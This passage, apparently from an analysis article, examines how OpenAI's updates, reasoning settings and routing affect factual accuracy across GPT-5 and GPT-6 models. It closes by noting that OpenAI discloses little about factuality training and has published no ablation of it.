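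A smaller update comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because it probably involved no new pre-training. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better in sensitive conversations. In an addendum to the system card, OpenAI reports that wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% and right answers fell from 46% to 44%. This could be noise, because the change is small and OpenAI had reported 47% wrong answers for GPT-5 main in August. There is no sign that the update made the model more accurate.

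### Reasoning effort and routing

A model's accuracy can change with how long it reasons, even when its training doesn't, and OpenAI doesn't always test at the same reasoning setting. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran all safety tests at the lowest setting available to users, because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use, and ran capability tests at the highest. The announcement of Astra instead gives each model's best score at any setting. On conversations flagged by users, OpenAI found that the GPT-6 models' gains were especially large at very low settings. People who use ChatGPT for quick answers may therefore have gained more than a comparison at the highest setting would suggest.

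GPT-5 in ChatGPT also used a router, which decided whether the fast model or the thinking model should answer. In August 2025, 9.6% of the fast model's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% of the thinking model's, so the accuracy a user got depended partly on the router's choices. OpenAI trained the router on when people switched models, how often they preferred each reply, and measurements of correctness. A better router could reduce errors even if neither model changed.

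### What OpenAI discloses about training

OpenAI describes Astra's training in a few sentences. The company used diverse data, filtered to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning that taught the model to refine its reasoning, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the make-up of the pre-training data to the way it graded replies during reinforcement learning, which is too broad a range to identify a cause. The section on hallucinations describes the test but not any training to improve the result. For the cheaper models, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* adds only that the company used "similar methods".

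The role of human feedback is even less clear. OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among GPT-5's training data, but doesn't say how much of it concerned factual accuracy or whether people or software judged the facts. In its account of the flagged conversations, OpenAI doesn't say whether it also used the users' error reports in training.

An ablation, in which developers train the same model with and without one ingredient, would answer much of this. For factual accuracy, OpenAI would need to train two copies of one pre-trained model, identically except for the factuality training, and test them with the same search tools and reasoning effort. It published a comparison of this kind for safe completions, so it could do the same for factual accuracy, but the hallucination sections of the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra cards contain no such comparison.
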